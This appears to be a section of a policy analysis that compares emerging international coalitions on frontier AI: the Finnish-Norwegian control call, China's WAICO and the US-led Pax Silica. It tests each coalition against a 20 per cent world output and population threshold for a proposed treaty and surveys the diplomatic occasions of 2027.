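Finland and Norway have gathered a group that looks more like the middle-power coalition that Conjecture and ControlAI want. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it on 21 September 2026. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatures from 20 states and the European Commission, including two from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. The states include Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

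France is not on the official list. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also lists Britain, Japan, India, the United States and China as absent. The statement remains open to other leaders, but few if any had joined by October. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still counted 20 countries and the European Union in October.

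The leaders call on companies to let independent evaluators test models before release, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That would be a very mild risk trigger, since crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. It also carries the names of individual leaders, whose successors could easily drop it.

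According to Infocom, a Greek publication, Stubb told POLITICO that he was trying to build momentum for wider participation, with the goal of eventually bringing in the United States and China. He added that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. He would prefer a new UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the body's form open so that governments wary of the United Nations would not object.

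The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. This made the call easier to sign, and would make it easier for Washington and Beijing to sign too. But it also means that the signatories have not shown that they are ready for embargoes, or even for limits on training. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported the call because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. That reason does not commit a government to closing its market to American AI.

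Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-rights group, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on. He would rather see the European Union and the United States enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. Governments could do this while they negotiated. But prosecution mostly follows harm, so it offers less protection against an irreversible loss of control.

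### The organisation in Shanghai

China has gone further than Finland and Norway by founding an organisation through a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025 (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include Russia and Brazil, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

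China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. Its spokesman described the organisation as still being set up, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Most signatories have therefore yet to show that they will formally accept membership.

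The voting rules give China less control than one might expect. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that a Council makes the decisions and can meet only if two-thirds of the members attend. It first seeks consensus, and if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend. If only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 could adopt a decision that China opposed.

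In practice they rarely would, because the headquarters is in Shanghai and many members depend on China for money or technology. AidData, a laboratory at an American university, found Chinese grants and loans for projects involving AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*.

WAICO's founding agreement says that it should make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), so its remit includes safety. But when China's foreign ministry described WAICO's work in November, it mentioned practical cooperation and training for developing countries but not limits on advanced models. China has not offered such limits elsewhere either.

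WAICO's one advantage over the other possible founding groups is that China is already a member. A protocol on frontier AI that China ratified would cover one of the two largest powers from the start. But the United States would then have to join an organisation that its main rival founded and hosts. None of WAICO's other members is a main supplier of advanced processors, memory or lithography machines, so they would have little to withhold from either power.

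### Washington's supply-chain partners

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with several allies to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other Pax Silica signatories: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

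The declaration is about protecting and spreading AI. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces its opening and lists five proposed working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
- security and resilience

The signatories also say they will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, VOA reports, but none of these commitments limits what an American laboratory may train.

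Pax Silica still matters for a treaty because it includes states that the treaty would need. Japan and South Korea make essential materials and memory for chips, India has a large population, and none of the three signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Their officials will also gain practice in running joint export controls. A treaty could use similar controls, but the members would have to apply them to the United States, which organised Pax Silica.

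### Which groups would pass the 20 per cent test?

The Conjecture and ControlAI agreement would become active once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world output and world population. The table applies that test using rough figures for 2025, with output at market exchange rates. For WAICO it uses the 29 original founders listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. Supercar Blondie is a popular technology site, but its list matches Stan's regional counts.

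| Group | World output | World population | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call: 20 states | 15% | 6% | No |
| The call with the whole European Union | 25% | 9% | No |
| WAICO: 29 founders | 25% | 36% | Yes |
| WAICO without China | 8% | 19% | No |
| The call with the whole Union, and WAICO without China | 32% | 27% | Yes |

The Finnish and Norwegian group fails mainly because it has too few people. Counting the whole European Union overstates the group's size, since the Commission president's signature does not commit the member states, and France, Italy and Poland did not take part. India would help most. If it joined the twenty states, they would have 24 per cent of the world's people but only 19 per cent of its output, just short of the threshold. Adding Britain would raise output to 22 per cent.

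WAICO passes the test only because China belongs to it. Without China, the group would still have more than 20 per cent of the population if the nine states that signed after the original 29 are counted, but it would have less than half the required output. The drafters also meant the coalition to put pressure on both superpowers, so a group that passes because one of them leads it would not serve their purpose.

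The nine countries in Pax Silica that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States have about 15 per cent of the world's output and 21 per cent of its population. Adding Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands would raise their share of output to about 21 per cent, and the group would then pass without the United States or China. It would also have a much stronger position in the chip supply than the other two groups, but many of its members rely on the United States for defence.

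### Like-minded or diverse founders?

Some officials would start with like-minded countries. Chatham House reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of such countries to build and govern secure, democratic technology. These countries find it easier to share test results and secret information with one another. Many already belong to the same alliances, and their courts and newspapers make it harder for a government to cheat unnoticed.

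But a treaty of rich democracies would fail the population test, and China would probably treat it as one of the "exclusive groupings" it says it opposes. Such a treaty would also leave large markets open to companies that refused its conditions. A developer that lost its European customers could look for new ones in Indonesia, Brazil or Nigeria.

A diverse group avoids some of this, and neither superpower could easily dismiss it as a front for its rival, but its members would find it harder to agree. The combined group in the table's last row includes Russia, which is under European Union sanctions over its war in Ukraine, and the group could hardly let Russian inspectors into a Dutch data centre. Without Russia, the group would lose about two percentage points on each measure but still pass easily.

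Governments that disagree about human rights can still fear the same AI accident. The Finnish and Norwegian call seems to have been written with this in mind. It mentions human control and international law but not democracy or human rights, and both Norway and Bahrain signed it. The Council of Europe convention is entirely about protecting human rights and democracy. That is reasonable for that treaty, but the same focus would keep many governments out of a treaty on frontier AI. A narrow treaty on dangerous systems would attract more of them. However, its democratic members would be working with governments that use AI to watch their own citizens, and would have to raise their objections to that surveillance in other forums.

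Six signatories of the call already have ties to one of the rival camps. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa helped to found WAICO, while Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. Together the six have only about 3 per cent of world output and 2 per cent of world population, so they could not sustain a treaty on their own. They could serve as hosts and go-betweens, since each is on reasonable terms with a power that the others may find hard to approach.

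### Pressure to choose a side

That middle ground may be shrinking. The Korea Times quotes the US State Department as saying that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while they engage substantively in initiatives with a competing vision for AI. By August 2026 the department had also drafted, but not sent, a letter to the 35 countries that signed a separate American statement on AI opportunities in June. According to ChinaTechNews, the draft warned against "duplicative initiatives" and included the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It did not name China or WAICO.

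Kazakhstan shows what such a country could lose. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. Kazakhstan has an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to 10 billion dollars, that would pay for a cluster of data centres. Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record 2.8 billion dollars in 2025. "Everyone is hedging," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told The Korea Times. Indonesia also wants to benefit from both camps, and Singapore has said it is considering joining WAICO.

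China's approach is softer, at least in public. China says that WAICO is open to everyone, and it offers loans, training and open-weight models that cost little to use. Kyle Chan of Brookings says the approaches differ because Washington already has a network of allies, while Beijing still needs to win other countries over. He calls the undecided ones "swing countries". Being undecided gives them some bargaining power, which they would lose if they had to commit to one side.

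Washington does not seem to have punished anyone for signing the call. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it in September, and eight weeks later they were among the nine partners in San Francisco. That is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how Washington would react to a binding treaty, because the call costs American companies nothing. A treaty that closed markets to them would look much more like a competing vision, and Britain and Germany would have a lot at stake. Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think alignment with the United States may be vital to both countries for access to data centres and chips.

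Founders could lower the risk by keeping the treaty separate from both camps. They could house it at the United Nations, invite the United States and China to observe the negotiations, and apply every condition to companies from both countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed both WAICO and the Finnish and Norwegian call, so the organisation is at least acceptable to the governments behind each. The Trump administration would still be hostile to global regulation, but other governments would find it easier to explain a UN treaty to Washington than a Chinese or European one.

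### Occasions in 2027

Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. Chatham House says AI will be central to Britain's programme, and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised British leadership on a global AI agreement in his speech to the UN General Assembly. Støre also wants the G7 and the British presidency to take up the call, according to Infocom. Britain has not joined the call itself, which is awkward, although it may help Britain act as a neutral chair. The G20 works by consensus, so it could endorse negotiations only if neither the United States nor China objected.

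Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in June. These summits began in Britain in 2023 and have produced voluntary declarations, but important governments refused to sign some of them. A founding group could announce the start of treaty negotiations there without everyone's agreement.

At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, with "independent, credible oversight", according to The Brussels Times. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to turn the request into negotiations. Members could meet the 2027 deadline with a general text, just as their climate negotiations first produced a framework convention, but they are very unlikely to agree on verified limits for frontier AI within a year.

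The mine ban is an example of a fast treaty. In October 1996, Canada challenged other governments to sign a ban in December 1997, fourteen months later, and the treaty entered into force fifteen months after that. If founders started in Geneva in June 2027 and kept the same pace, they would sign in August 2028 and the treaty would take effect in November 2029. By then, the United States would have a new president and, at the recent growth rate, the world would have about eighteen times as much AI computing capacity as when they began.
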